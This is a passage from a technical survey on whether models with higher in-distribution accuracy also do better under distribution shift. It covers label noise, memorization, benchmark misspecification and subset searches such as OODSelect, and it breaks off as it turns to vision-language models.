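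The defence is weaker when the choice is between checkpoints of the same model. The decline on the tumour slides also appeared among ordinary ERM classifiers, though it was small. Teney and colleagues found a larger trade-off when they fine-tuned a small language model on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Some topics, such as religion, are spuriously associated with toxicity in the training data. Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy usually peaked at different epochs. When the researchers trained only a linear classifier on the frozen language model, the same epochs were nearly best for both measures.

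Tuning models well does not avoid the trade-off if it occurs among the best models. On the school portraits, Teney and colleagues found that ID and OOD accuracy mostly rose together, but a small trade-off appeared at the highest accuracies. The weaker models produce the plot's upward slope, but a developer would choose from the most accurate models, where the two accuracies no longer rise together.

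The survey also leaves out some models that a developer might want. Wenzel and colleagues varied architectures, augmentations and fine-tuning settings, but did not include methods such as group DRO, which slightly lowered ID accuracy on Waterbirds but greatly raised worst-group accuracy. A developer who expects birds on unfamiliar backgrounds would have good reason to choose group DRO, and a survey of ordinary fine-tuning cannot show how that choice would affect accuracy.

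## Noisy labels in digit and satellite images

Large datasets usually contain some wrong labels, and a network with enough capacity can fit these too. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues argue that fitting them can change the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy from positive to negative. In their two image datasets, ID and OOD accuracy rose together when the training data contained a spurious feature but no wrong labels. The correlation became negative when they also added enough label noise (training labels that are wrong with some probability) and trained the networks until they fit the whole training set, wrong labels included (interpolation). Teney and colleagues found negative correlations without adding noise, so the two groups seem to disagree about what a negative correlation requires.

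### Digits with more and more wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on variants of Colored MNIST that differed in the noise rate $\eta$, the probability that a training label is wrong. The networks had three fully connected layers, with widths from 16 to 2,048 units, and all reached zero training error. The OOD test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. The ranges below are approximate readings from their plots.

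| Noise rate $\eta$ | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% to 95% | 85% to 88% | Positive |
| 0.15 | 84% to 87% | 53% to 55% | Positive |
| 0.2 | 83% to 86% | 46% to 49% | Negative |
| 0.25 | 80% to 83% | 41% to 44% | Negative |

The last column follows their text, where they place the change of sign between 0.15 and 0.2. In the caption for the same plots, they write only that accuracy on the line degrades as noise increases. They give no slopes or correlation coefficients, so the crossing point is uncertain.

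At a label noise rate of 0.15, the networks have already lost about 32 points of OOD accuracy, although the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy is still positive. Networks trained at the same rate differ by only about 3 points, so correcting the labels would help far more than choosing the right width. Plotting all four groups together would also hide the reversal here, because the noisier groups would be lower on both axes and the overall trend would be upward.

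Label noise has two effects in this dataset, and the experiment does not separate them. As in the original Colored MNIST, wrong labels make shape, but not colour, a less reliable predictor. That can reverse the ranking even among models that memorize nothing. Every network in the experiment also interpolated, so the noise forced it to memorize wrong labels.

The strength of the colour cue is also unclear. The paper gives the fraction of images "with correlated label and colour" as 0.35 and 0.7 in two training domains and 0.1 in the test set. If the remaining images have the opposite colour, colour matches the label in only 52.5% of training images on average, so a network would gain little from using it. If they have random colours, colour matches the label in about 76% of training images and 55% of test images, so relying on it should not push accuracy below 50%. OOD accuracy is below 50%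 at the two highest noise rates, so neither reading fits the results well.

### Satellite images with half the labels wrong

The second dataset, FMoW-CS, allows a better test because some of the networks trained on it did not interpolate. It consists of satellite images that Shi and colleagues resampled so that the region predicts the label. Sanyal and colleagues kept five labels and paired each with a region, for example smokestacks with Europe and places of worship with Africa. In the training set, 90% of the images follow these pairs. The OOD images come from a later period and lack this imposed pairing.

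The noise rate is 0.5, which would make the labels useless if there were only two classes. With five classes, the correct label is still the most common one for any kind of image, as long as the errors are spread over the other four.

They then fine-tuned about 400 networks pretrained on ImageNet. The networks were ResNets of four depths and DenseNet-121, with various widths, learning rates and penalties on large weights. The ranges are again approximate readings from the plots.

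| Training data | Interpolation | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region cue, no noise | Yes | 80% to 92% | 51% to 60% | Positive |
| Region cue, noise | Yes | 45% to 75% | 40% to 46% | Negative |
| Region cue, noise | No | 60% to 80% | 36% to 54% | Positive, but weaker than without noise |
| No region cue, noise | Not stated | 48% to 64% | 42% to 45% | Almost zero |

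The change of period does not explain the reversal by itself, because Miller and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between accuracy on earlier and later images from the same source. Label noise without the region cue removed the correlation but did not make it negative. In this dataset, the correlation therefore became negative only when the region cue, label noise and interpolation were all present.

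The evidence that interpolation matters is weaker than a controlled comparison would give, because the networks that did not interpolate had stopped early, had stronger regularization or were narrower, and each of these can change which features a network uses. Sorting networks by whether they reached 100% training accuracy also groups them by a result of training rather than by a setting. Training the same networks with the same settings and saving a checkpoint just before they interpolate would isolate the effect of interpolation.

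### How memorized labels make a model fragile

Suppose two satellite images clearly show a smokestack, but one is mislabeled "place of worship". The core feature, the smokestack, is the same in both, so a model cannot use it to fit both labels. It has to use something else that distinguishes the images, such as a patch of shadow or the texture of a field. These are called nuisance features. Unlike a spurious feature, a nuisance feature has no general relation to the label, but with enough of them a model can single out any training image.

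On new ID images, nuisance features vary in all directions, so their effects partly cancel. This is one reason a model can sometimes fit wrong labels and still do well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks concerns data with far more dimensions than examples. The usual definition of benign overfitting covers only new data from the training distribution. A distribution shift can move many nuisance features at once, and if it moves them against the model's weights, their effects add up instead of cancelling.

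Sanyal and colleagues suggest that a spurious feature makes this worse. Models learn simple spurious features early and may neglect the more complex core features. The neglected core features then act as additional nuisance features, which the model can use to memorize noisy labels.

### The theorem

Their theorem concerns a linear classifier with weights $\hat{w}$, which predicts the positive class when the score $\hat{w}\cdot x$ is above zero. Some features carry the signal and could separate the two classes perfectly on their own. The rest are nuisance features. The shift adds a random vector $\delta$ to the input and changes only the nuisance features, each independently. Let $m$ be the number of nuisance features to which the classifier gives a non-zero weight. The theorem has three conditions:

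- **Sensitivity:** each of these $m$ weights has a size of at least $\tau$ and at most $M$.
- **Alignment:** on average, the shift lowers the score by at least $\gamma$ for each unit of total weight on the nuisance features.
- **Small margin:** before the shift, no positive score is greater than $\tau\gamma m$, the smallest average drop that the first two conditions guarantee.

Let $s$ be the highest score before the shift and $\sigma$ a bound on how widely each feature's shift varies around its average. For any example with a positive score, the probability that the shift brings the score down to zero or below is then at least

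$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{m\,(\tau\gamma - s/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

The average drop grows in proportion to $m$, but the random variation around it grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, so a few more nuisance features can make a large difference. Suppose every nuisance weight is 0.1 (so $\tau = M = 0.1$), $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.25, and the highest score is 0.5.

| Nuisance features in use ($m$) | Guaranteed probability of losing a positive score |
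|---|---|
| 20 | 0% |
| 25 | 39% |
| 30 | 81% |
| 40 | 99% |

The theorem does not involve label noise or training, so a separate argument must show that memorizing noise produces such weights. Sanyal and colleagues provide one for the smallest-weight linear model that fits noisy data exactly. Under certain assumptions about the noise, they give a lower bound on the model's largest nuisance weight. But the sensitivity condition requires a lower bound on every nuisance weight the model uses, so this result does not fully establish it.

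The theorem also bounds only OOD error, so proving an inverse correlation would require showing that ID accuracy rises as $m$ grows. A corollary relaxes the third condition so that only a fraction $\rho$ of examples needs a small margin, and the paper treats $1-\rho$ as an upper limit on ID error. But the definition of $\rho$ uses the class the model predicts, whether or not the prediction is right, so $1-\rho$ does not limit ID error.

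### A simulation with 300 features

To test the argument, Sanyal and colleagues generated data with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features. They flipped 20% of the training labels and fitted logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, so they could count the nuisance features each model used. They varied the size of the training set and measured ID accuracy on new examples with correct labels.

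As the training set grew, the models used more nuisance features and gave them more weight. The number of features and their weight both grew faster at higher noise rates. Without noise, ID accuracy ranged from about 93% to 96% and OOD accuracy from about 90% to 94%, and the two rose together. With 20% noise, ID accuracy rose from about 60% to 70% while OOD accuracy fell from about 52% to 50%. Guessing would score 50%, so even before the fall the models were barely better than chance after the shift.

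The simulated shift is also unusual because it differs for each model, whereas most plots of ID and OOD accuracy test every model on the same shifted data. After a model is trained, the simulation moves each nuisance feature by 0.25 on average in the direction that lowers that model's score. This resembles a deliberate attack on the model more than a change of camera or hospital.

Another simulation tests how much this alignment matters by varying the angle between the average shift and the direction that lowers the score fastest. With noisy labels, the correlation was negative at angles below 45° and became more positive as the angle approached 90°. Without noise, it was positive at every angle. According to the paper, the theorem requires only slight alignment, but that was not enough to make the correlation negative in the simulation.

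As in Miller and colleagues' small mathematical model, a fixed random direction in 299 dimensions is usually within a few degrees of 90° to a given model's weights. For memorization to produce an inverse correlation, something must therefore align the shift with the weights of many models at once. A shared spurious feature could do this, since models trained on the same data tend to use it in the same direction. That would fit the satellite results, where label noise without the region cue left the correlation near zero.

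### Can more data make the reversal worse?

At a noise rate of 20%, a training set of 200 examples contains about 40 wrong labels, and one of 400 contains about 80. The additional correct labels help the model estimate the core feature, which raises ID accuracy, but memorizing the additional wrong labels requires more nuisance features. If the shift moves those features against the model's weights, OOD accuracy falls. Sanyal and colleagues demonstrated this effect of adding data only in the linear simulation.

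Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, found the opposite in a similar simulation. They also used logistic regression with noisy labels, with 5 core, 5 spurious and 3,000 nuisance features, but more training data reduced every test error, including the error on the minority group where the spurious feature misleads. The results probably differ because of the type of shift. Their shift changes the proportions of the groups but not the distribution of the nuisance features, so it doesn't make the memorized weights more harmful.

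Their theory also explains why more data can help. A model that relies on the core feature has to memorize only the wrong labels. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize every example where that feature disagrees with the label. If the spurious feature agrees with the correct label with probability $p$, then among $n$ examples the second model has

$$n(1-p)(1-2\eta)$$

more examples to memorize. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smaller weights. The spurious feature usually needs smaller weights than the core feature, but each memorized example adds to the total. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $p = 0.99$, the spurious model has 10 more examples to memorize when there is no noise and 5 more at a noise rate of 0.25. Noise therefore reduces the advantage of the core feature, and more data increases it.

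More data is thus likely to help when the main danger is a spurious feature with enough counterexamples in the training set, but it can hurt when the shift disturbs the features used for memorization. Teney and colleagues caution that, even without noise, if a class appears more often with one background than with others, collecting more images in the same way preserves the imbalance. They cite evidence that CLIP's robustness comes from the distribution of its training data rather than the amount.

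### Reversals without added noise

The reversals on bird photographs, research titles and tumour slides needed no added noise. Interpolation is not necessary either, at least in the part of the network that varied in the tumour experiment. That part, the last layer, had about a thousand weights per class, far too few to fit arbitrary labels on all the training patches. The frozen layers below may have memorized some patches, but they were the same for every classifier in a plot. The regression example with a noisy spurious feature shows the same in theory, because its errors are computed over entire distributions and there is no training set to memorize. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its test loss, which implies that this reliance can improve ID performance.

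Memorization can also cause a reversal when every label is correct. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes on Waterbirds and CelebA, giving the rare groups more weight. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and the task is to recognize blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature. Larger models had higher average accuracy but lower worst-group accuracy.

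| Dataset | Best worst-group accuracy, small models | Worst-group accuracy, models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | about 74% | below 40% for the largest |
| Waterbirds | 73% | 58% at best |

A model that relies on the background can fit a waterbird on land only by memorizing it, just as it would have to memorize a wrong label. Sagawa and colleagues tested this explanation on simulated data. When they removed the spurious feature or made the groups equally large, greater model size no longer reduced worst-group accuracy. On the image datasets, models trained without the extra weight on rare groups had poor worst-group accuracy at every size, so the drop in worst-group accuracy with size also depended on the training method.

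Sanyal and colleagues claim only that a spurious correlation alone was not enough to cause a reversal in their datasets, and they leave open whether it can be enough elsewhere. Even without added noise, the input may not determine every label. Qiao and Low point out that missing information in the input can be treated as label noise. A paper's title, for instance, often fits several subject categories. This ambiguity makes a spurious feature useful even to a model that memorizes nothing, as in Colored MNIST. Wrong labels can therefore contribute to a reversal, but they are not necessary for one.

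### The data or the models?

Sanyal and colleagues compared finished networks with different widths, architectures and learning rates, while Teney and colleagues followed networks from epoch to epoch. The rising line for satellite images without noise includes only networks that had fitted the whole training set, so it would not show whether OOD accuracy had peaked and declined earlier in training. It also pools five architectures, whose differences in general performance push the correlation upwards. The experiment therefore does not rule out a trade-off between in-distribution and OOD accuracy across checkpoints trained on clean labels.

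The linear simulation gives evidence that the sign of the correlation depends on which models are compared. With the same noisy data, Sanyal and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on the weights raised both ID and OOD accuracy. More training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. Models with different penalties would therefore show a positive correlation, and models trained on different amounts of data would show a negative one, even though the noise rate and the method of constructing the shift are the same.

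The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy also depends on the data. On the satellite images, adding label noise changed its sign among interpolating networks drawn from the same range of architectures and settings.

Another way to build a population of models is to vary the amount of label noise. On the digits, more noise lowered both ID and OOD accuracy. By contrast, *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (2023) reports that slight noise in the pretraining data could improve ID performance but always reduced OOD performance. A developer who chose between pretrained models by ID accuracy could then prefer the one pretrained on noisier data. Clean labels for the final task do not remove the problem, because the noise affected the features the models learned during pretraining.

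More recent papers study label noise with other goals. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) cites the negative correlation as background to training on several domains with noisy labels. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examines OOD detection, where a model must recognize unfamiliar inputs rather than label them correctly. Across models trained with noisy labels, higher ID accuracy was correlated with better detection, at about 0.71. But even accurate models could have low confidence on ID examples they misclassified, which made those examples hard to distinguish from unfamiliar ones.

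Saving the satellite networks at every epoch, with and without label noise, would help show how much each factor contributes. If OOD accuracy declined late in training only with noisy labels, memorizing wrong labels would be the likely cause. If it also declined with clean labels, the choice of models would partly explain the rising line among finished networks.

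## How often benchmarks show the inverse pattern

Most of the reversals described so far come from researchers who were looking for them, so they show that the order of models can reverse but not how often it does. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited leading OOD datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They see this as a fault in the datasets, arguing that if ID and OOD accuracy rise together on a benchmark, its shift probably does not penalize reliance on spurious features. In that case, the benchmark cannot test whether a model is robust to those features, and its positive correlation is weak evidence that reversals are rare.

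### Which shifts can expose a spurious feature

A benchmark is called well-specified if the best in-distribution predictor has lower out-of-distribution accuracy than the best predictor that uses only core features. On a misspecified benchmark, as Stanford HAI explains, models can use every correlation in the training data and still do well after the shift. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), a benchmark is suitable if the spurious correlation reverses after the shift or its signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

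A small example shows how weak the signal has to become. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature is $y$ plus Gaussian noise, both before and after the shift. The spurious feature is $y$ plus noise before the shift and $ry$ plus noise after it. All the noise is independent, with a standard deviation of 1. For a linear classifier with weights $u$ on the core feature and $v$ on the spurious one, scaled so that $u^2 + v^2 = 1$,

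$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) = u + v, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = u + rv.$$

The best ID classifier weights the two features equally and is 92.1% accurate before the shift. A classifier that uses only the core feature is 84.1% accurate both before and after.

| Spurious signal after the shift ($r$) | OOD accuracy of the best ID classifier | Well-specified? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 92.1% | No |
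| 0.7 | 88.5% | No |
| 0.4 | 83.9% | Yes, barely |
| 0 | 76.0% | Yes |
| −1 (full reversal) | 50.0% | Yes |

The threshold is $r = \sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41. The spurious feature has to lose more than half its signal, but it does not have to reverse. With the coloured digits, it was enough for colour to become less reliable than shape, because each model followed either colour or shape on any given image. Here the best ID classifier combines both features, and the extra information makes up for some of the lost signal.

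The same example shows why a well-specified shift and a perfect positive line do not occur together. For every classifier to lie on one line, $u + rv$ must equal $a(u + v) + b$ for all weights. Reversing the signs of both weights shows that $b = 0$. Setting $u = 1$ and $v = 0$ then gives $a = 1$, and setting $u = 0$ and $v = 1$ gives $r = 1$. The perfect line therefore occurs only at $r = 1$, where there is no shift and the example is not well-specified. This single value has measure zero, meaning that it has no length on the continuous scale of $r$.

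The reverse inference, that a positive line means the benchmark is misspecified, is less secure because researchers test a limited set of models. Suppose every model weights the two features equally but also gives some weight to irrelevant features, which reduces its signal to a fraction $k$ of the ideal. Its probit accuracies are $\sqrt{2}\,k$ ID and $(1+r)k/\sqrt{2}$ OOD. As $k$ varies, the models fall exactly on a line with slope $(1+r)/2$.

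With $r = 0$, a model with $k = 0.5$ scores 76.0% ID and 63.8% OOD, and a model with $k = 1$ scores 92.1% and 76.0%. The plot shows accuracy on the line, although the benchmark is well-specified and a core-only classifier would reach 84.1% OOD. The plotted models all rely equally on the spurious feature, so the plot cannot show how much that reliance lowers OOD accuracy.

### Positive trends on seven common test sets

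Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report correlations for several widely used benchmarks in their study of aggregation. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset, varying the architecture, pretraining, initialization and hyperparameters. The table gives the rank correlation and the Pearson correlation between probit accuracies, which measures how closely the models follow a straight line.

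| Dataset | OOD data | Models trained | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (pictures in four styles) | Sketches | 2,804 | +0.81 | +0.67 |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | The LabelMe collection | 4,200 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | A fourth location | 2,980 | +0.89 | +0.60 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour slides) | Hospital 4 | 944 | +0.99 | +0.81 |
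| Camelyon17 (tumour slides) | Hospital 5 | 944 | +0.80 | +0.48 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | A different mix of identity groups | 710 | +0.98 | +0.90 |
| Chest X-rays from five sources | MIMIC-CXR, from one institution | 1,800 | +0.85 | +0.84 |

All seven correlations are positive, but on several datasets the models' ranking changes much more between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy than the Pearson correlation suggests. A group of very weak models can produce a high Pearson correlation if they score far below the rest on both accuracies. On VLCS, the Pearson correlation is 0.95 but the rank correlation is only 0.61, so in-distribution accuracy is a less reliable guide for choosing between two fairly similar models than the Pearson correlation suggests.

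Where these results seem to contradict earlier ones, the comparisons differ. The two tumour test sets contain 129,838 and 146,722 patches, far more than the validation and test hospitals used by Teney and colleagues supplied, so they come from different hospitals. The table therefore doesn't include the unusually distinctive test hospital. For CivilComments, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues correlated average accuracy across many language models, whereas Teney and colleagues found the trade-off in worst-group accuracy across the epochs of one small model. The same dataset can therefore count as a positive or a negative case, depending on the measure and the models.

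### Four datasets out of five

Teney and colleagues come closest to counting how often the inverse pattern appears. Besides the tumour slides, they tested five datasets from the OOD literature, which they chose without knowing what pattern each would show. They report inverse correlations "to different extent" on four of the five.

| Dataset | OOD measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv titles | Accuracy on later papers | Clear trade-off |
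| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | Trade-off with fine-tuning, almost none with a linear probe |
| School portraits | Average and worst-period accuracy | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital records | Ranking of later patients | Mostly positive |

The count depends on how the inverse pattern is defined. If OOD performance must fall over most of the plot, only the first two datasets qualify. If average OOD accuracy must also fall, only the arXiv titles qualify, and changes in class frequencies explain part of that result. Five datasets are too few to estimate a rate reliably. Even if they were a random sample, four out of five would be compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%.

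Teney and colleagues also searched earlier papers for cases, many of which the original researchers had not emphasized:

- Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, constructed CIFAR-10-Neg, a set of images on which classifiers with higher ID accuracy do worse. Ordinary test sets for CIFAR-10 show some of the clearest positive lines, so the choice of images alone can change the direction.
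- Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues reported results on three benchmarks for natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI, and these results show a clear inverse pattern. Their question-answering data had milder shifts and showed a positive correlation.
- Liang, Mao and colleagues compared accuracy on different subgroups of the data and found curved relationships. The correlation was negative among some models and positive among others, with a transition point between them.
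- Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues included plots in which OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, peaks and then falls, forming a bell shape.
- Xie, Kumar and colleagues discussed inverse correlations on the CelebA portraits, within a trend that was positive overall.

The list also includes a study by McCoy, Min and Linzen, in which language models trained with different seeds had similar ID accuracy but very different accuracy on a harder test set. Plotting accuracy on the harder set against ID accuracy gives a nearly vertical line rather than an inverse correlation.

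These examples show that reversals can go unnoticed in published results. They do not show how often this happens, because Teney and colleagues collected the cases that fit and did not count how many papers they would have to check to find one.

### Reversals inside a positive trend

A positive correlation over a whole test set can hide examples on which better ID models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues built a search method, OODSelect, to find them. It starts from a table $Z$ in which $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ classifies OOD example $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise. For a subset of $S$ examples, the accuracy of model $i$ is

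$$\text{acc}_i(s) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j Z_{ij}\,s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is 1 for examples in the subset and 0 for the rest. The method looks for the $s$ that makes the correlation between this accuracy and ID accuracy as low as possible. Trying every subset would take far too long, so it lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, adds a penalty if the values do not sum to $S$, and improves them step by step with gradient descent. The researchers ran a separate search for each subset size and treated a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal.

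The table gives the largest subset listed for each dataset under that rule, and the last column shows the rank correlation for that subset.

| OOD data | Examples in subset | Share of OOD data | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS sketches | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
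| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that outliers do not drive their results, citing the chest X-rays, where both measures turn negative. The conclusion does not hold for the sketches or hospital 5, where the rank correlation is positive and models with higher ID accuracy still tend to rank higher in OOD accuracy within the subset. At hospital 5, the largest subset with a rank correlation below −0.3 has 15,000 patches, or about 10% of the total.

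The strongest case is chest X-rays, where the task is to decide whether an image shows any abnormal finding. In a subset of 40,000 images, more than half the test set, the two correlations are −0.97 and −0.98. About 39% of the images in the 55,000-image subset have no finding, compared with 38% in the full set, so the search did not simply collect images of one class.

The subset does differ from the full set in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices. The label "Pleural Other", for conditions of the lining around the lungs, appears on 68% of images in the subset and 61% overall. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that models that were better at diagnosis overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. The seven-point difference in how common the label is gives only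 indirect evidence for this. Correlating ID accuracy with accuracy on all patients with the condition would test it directly.

The size of an inverse subset can also overstate how many examples cause the reversal. In a set of 100 images, for example, each one-point rise in ID accuracy might come with a 1-point fall in accuracy on 20 images, a 0.25-point rise on 57, and a 1.5-point rise on the other 23. Average accuracy over the first two groups, which total 77 images, then falls slightly as ID accuracy rises, while the average over all 100 rises by about 0.29 points. A search could therefore return 77 images as an inverse subset even though weaker models do better on only 20 of them.

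### What a search would find by chance

A search over tens of thousands of examples will find a subset with an inverse correlation even when there is no real pattern. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used 60% of their models for the search, or 1,080 of the 1,800 models for chest X-rays. If every model answered the 71,433 X-rays by flipping a coin, about half the images would show a slightly negative correlation with ID accuracy across those 1,080 models by luck, averaging about −0.02. Averaging over these images cancels most of the random variation but preserves the negative correlation they share, so accuracy on the subset would have a correlation of about −0.98 with ID accuracy across the same 1,080 models.

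A correlation that arose by luck in the sample of models would be close to zero for new models, which is why the held-out models matter. The researchers used another 20% of the models to choose the search settings and the last 20% to calculate the reported correlations. In a further test, they searched with some architecture families and evaluated on others, such as ResNets and vision transformers. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusion. Luck therefore cannot explain the large X-ray subsets.

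They also compared their subsets with three others of the same size:

- Random subsets mostly kept the positive correlation of the full set, except at very small sizes.
- Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples usually had correlations near zero when small and positive ones when large.
- Subsets of the images furthest from the training data, as measured by CLIP, often had positive correlations.

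These comparisons show that the method finds something other than hard or unusual images, but they do not rule out wrong labels in the test set. In a task with two classes, a model that is truly right 90% of the time scores 10% on mislabelled images, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 30%. The better model does worse on these images without using any spurious feature, and new models would show the same pattern. The researchers cite the most misclassified examples as evidence against this explanation. But if nearly every model fails on all of those examples, accuracy on them barely varies, and a correlation near zero is little evidence about mislabelled images that weaker models get "right".

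A better way to check whether wrong labels caused the reversal is to test models that were not trained on the ID data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models on the image subsets without fine-tuning them, and the correlations were positive, at 0.94 for the chest X-rays. Wrong labels should have produced the reversal here too, at least among models that can do the task. The result is consistent with the trained models having learned something misleading from the ID data, though it does not identify what.

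The selected images were not held out. A stricter test would train a model on half of the OOD data to recognize the selected images, use it to find similar images in the other half, and check whether the correlation is negative there too. This would show whether the subset represents a type of patient or scene that a developer could expect to see again.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote in one version of their paper that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of combining different examples, and in the NeurIPS version that it "can be". The second wording fits the evidence better because the method searches for the worst subset and the results vary so much between datasets.

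### Are the shifts mild, or are the harmful ones missing?

Positive correlations may be common because natural shifts are usually mild. Mania and Sra's measurements on ImageNet fit this explanation, and hospital data give it some support. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), ERM did worse than chance when the researchers planted an extreme spurious correlation and reversed it for the test. Methods designed for new domains significantly outperformed ERM only in such extreme cases. If strong reversals were common between hospitals, researchers would have less need to create them.

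The other explanation is that benchmarks leave out the shifts that cause reversals. Lynch and colleagues point out that DomainBed, a widely used suite of seven datasets, tests generalization to new domains. Of its datasets, only Colored MNIST specifically targets spurious correlations. In the satellite benchmark FMoW-WILDS, labels occur at different rates inside and outside Africa, but the test images come from later years and do not reverse the correlation between label and region. Waterbirds has a planted spurious feature, but its test set contains no new domain.

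*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured two kinds of shift, new features and changes in how features relate to the label, which Teney and colleagues suggest using to refine their ordering. Benchmarks fell into two groups, each dominated by one kind. If most datasets in a suite mainly add new features, the suite would rarely show the inverse pattern, however many datasets it contained.

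Designers also have good reasons to avoid some shifts. *NICO++* (2023) presents a benchmark with the largest change in the images and the smallest "concept shift" among the datasets it compares, and treats this combination as an advantage. Concept shift is a change in which label belongs to a given input, and keeping it small makes a test fairer. It differs from a change in a spurious feature such as the background, because a cow on a beach is still a cow. This shows that designers select the shifts they include, but not that they exclude misleading backgrounds.

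A spurious feature can still predict the label at a new hospital, as in a medical example described by Stanford HAI. Researchers trained a model to detect collapsed lungs, and it learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Patients with collapsed lungs at another hospital are likely to have tubes too, so a model that relies on them could also do well there. But it would fail on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A benchmark that only changes the hospital could therefore show a positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy even though the model is unsafe for its intended use.

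Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend building benchmarks from natural interventions, which are events that change the data without an experimenter's involvement. They give a pandemic as an example. A pandemic can quickly change which patients get chest X-rays and why, so cues that used to accompany a diagnosis may no longer predict it. Such data would test models under a strong shift without artificial images.

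The second explanation is a convincing criticism of the benchmarks, but it does not establish that reversals are common. If every dataset with a positive line counts as misspecified, no dataset can count as evidence that harmful shifts are rare. That rule makes sense for a demanding test of robustness, but it would bias an estimate of how often reversals occur. In the evidence so far, reversals in average accuracy over a whole natural test set seem uncommon across broad collections of models, while reversals within subgroups or between checkpoints are easier to find.

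### Why there is no overall rate

An unbiased estimate of how often the inverse pattern occurs would need a random sample of datasets, and nobody has one. Researchers choose datasets because they are available, difficult or suited to a particular argument. Stanford HAI reports that the audit recommends giving priority to benchmarks without accuracy on the line. If researchers follow this advice, inverse correlations will become more common in the literature even if nothing changes in practice.

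The models are not a random sample either, and there is no natural population of "all models" to draw from. The choice of models can change the sign of the correlation.

Even benchmarks built to test for spurious correlations do not all measure the same thing. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) reports that methods that do well on one benchmark often do poorly on another. It proposes measuring how much of a task's difficulty for a given model comes from the spurious correlation, and argues that valid benchmarks with similar difficulty should rank methods similarly. Adding up positive and negative results across benchmarks that fail this test would combine measurements of different things.

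It is possible to estimate how often the inverse pattern occurs in a narrower population. A hospital network could draw random pairs from a list of all its sites, train an agreed set of models at the first site in each pair, and save checkpoints at fixed intervals. Comparing accuracy at the first site with average and worst-group accuracy at the second would show how often the more accurate models at the first site do worse at the second. The result would apply only to that task, those models and that kind of shift between sites.

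## Vision-language models, reward models and question answering

Most models in the earlier experiments learned one task from one labelled dataset. Developers now often start with a large model pretrained on huge amounts of text or images, and either use it unchanged or fine-tune it. Researchers can rarely draw held-out data from the pretraining distribution, so they often use accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions in place of ID accuracy.

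Researchers can test for a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy in these models in two ways. They can measure the correlation between the two accuracies across many models, or they can train one model in different ways and measure how much ID accuracy it loses when it relies less on a spurious feature. As in the surveys of image classifiers, the two methods can give different results, because differences in general skill between models can hide a trade-off within each model.

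### A positive correlation across 194 models

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared accuracy on ImageNet with worst-group accuracy on the CelebA portraits and on UrbanCars for 194 public models that match images with text. Such a model can classify a picture without training for the task by choosing the description that fits it best, such as "a photo of a sports car". The UrbanCars task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and an added object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead the model.

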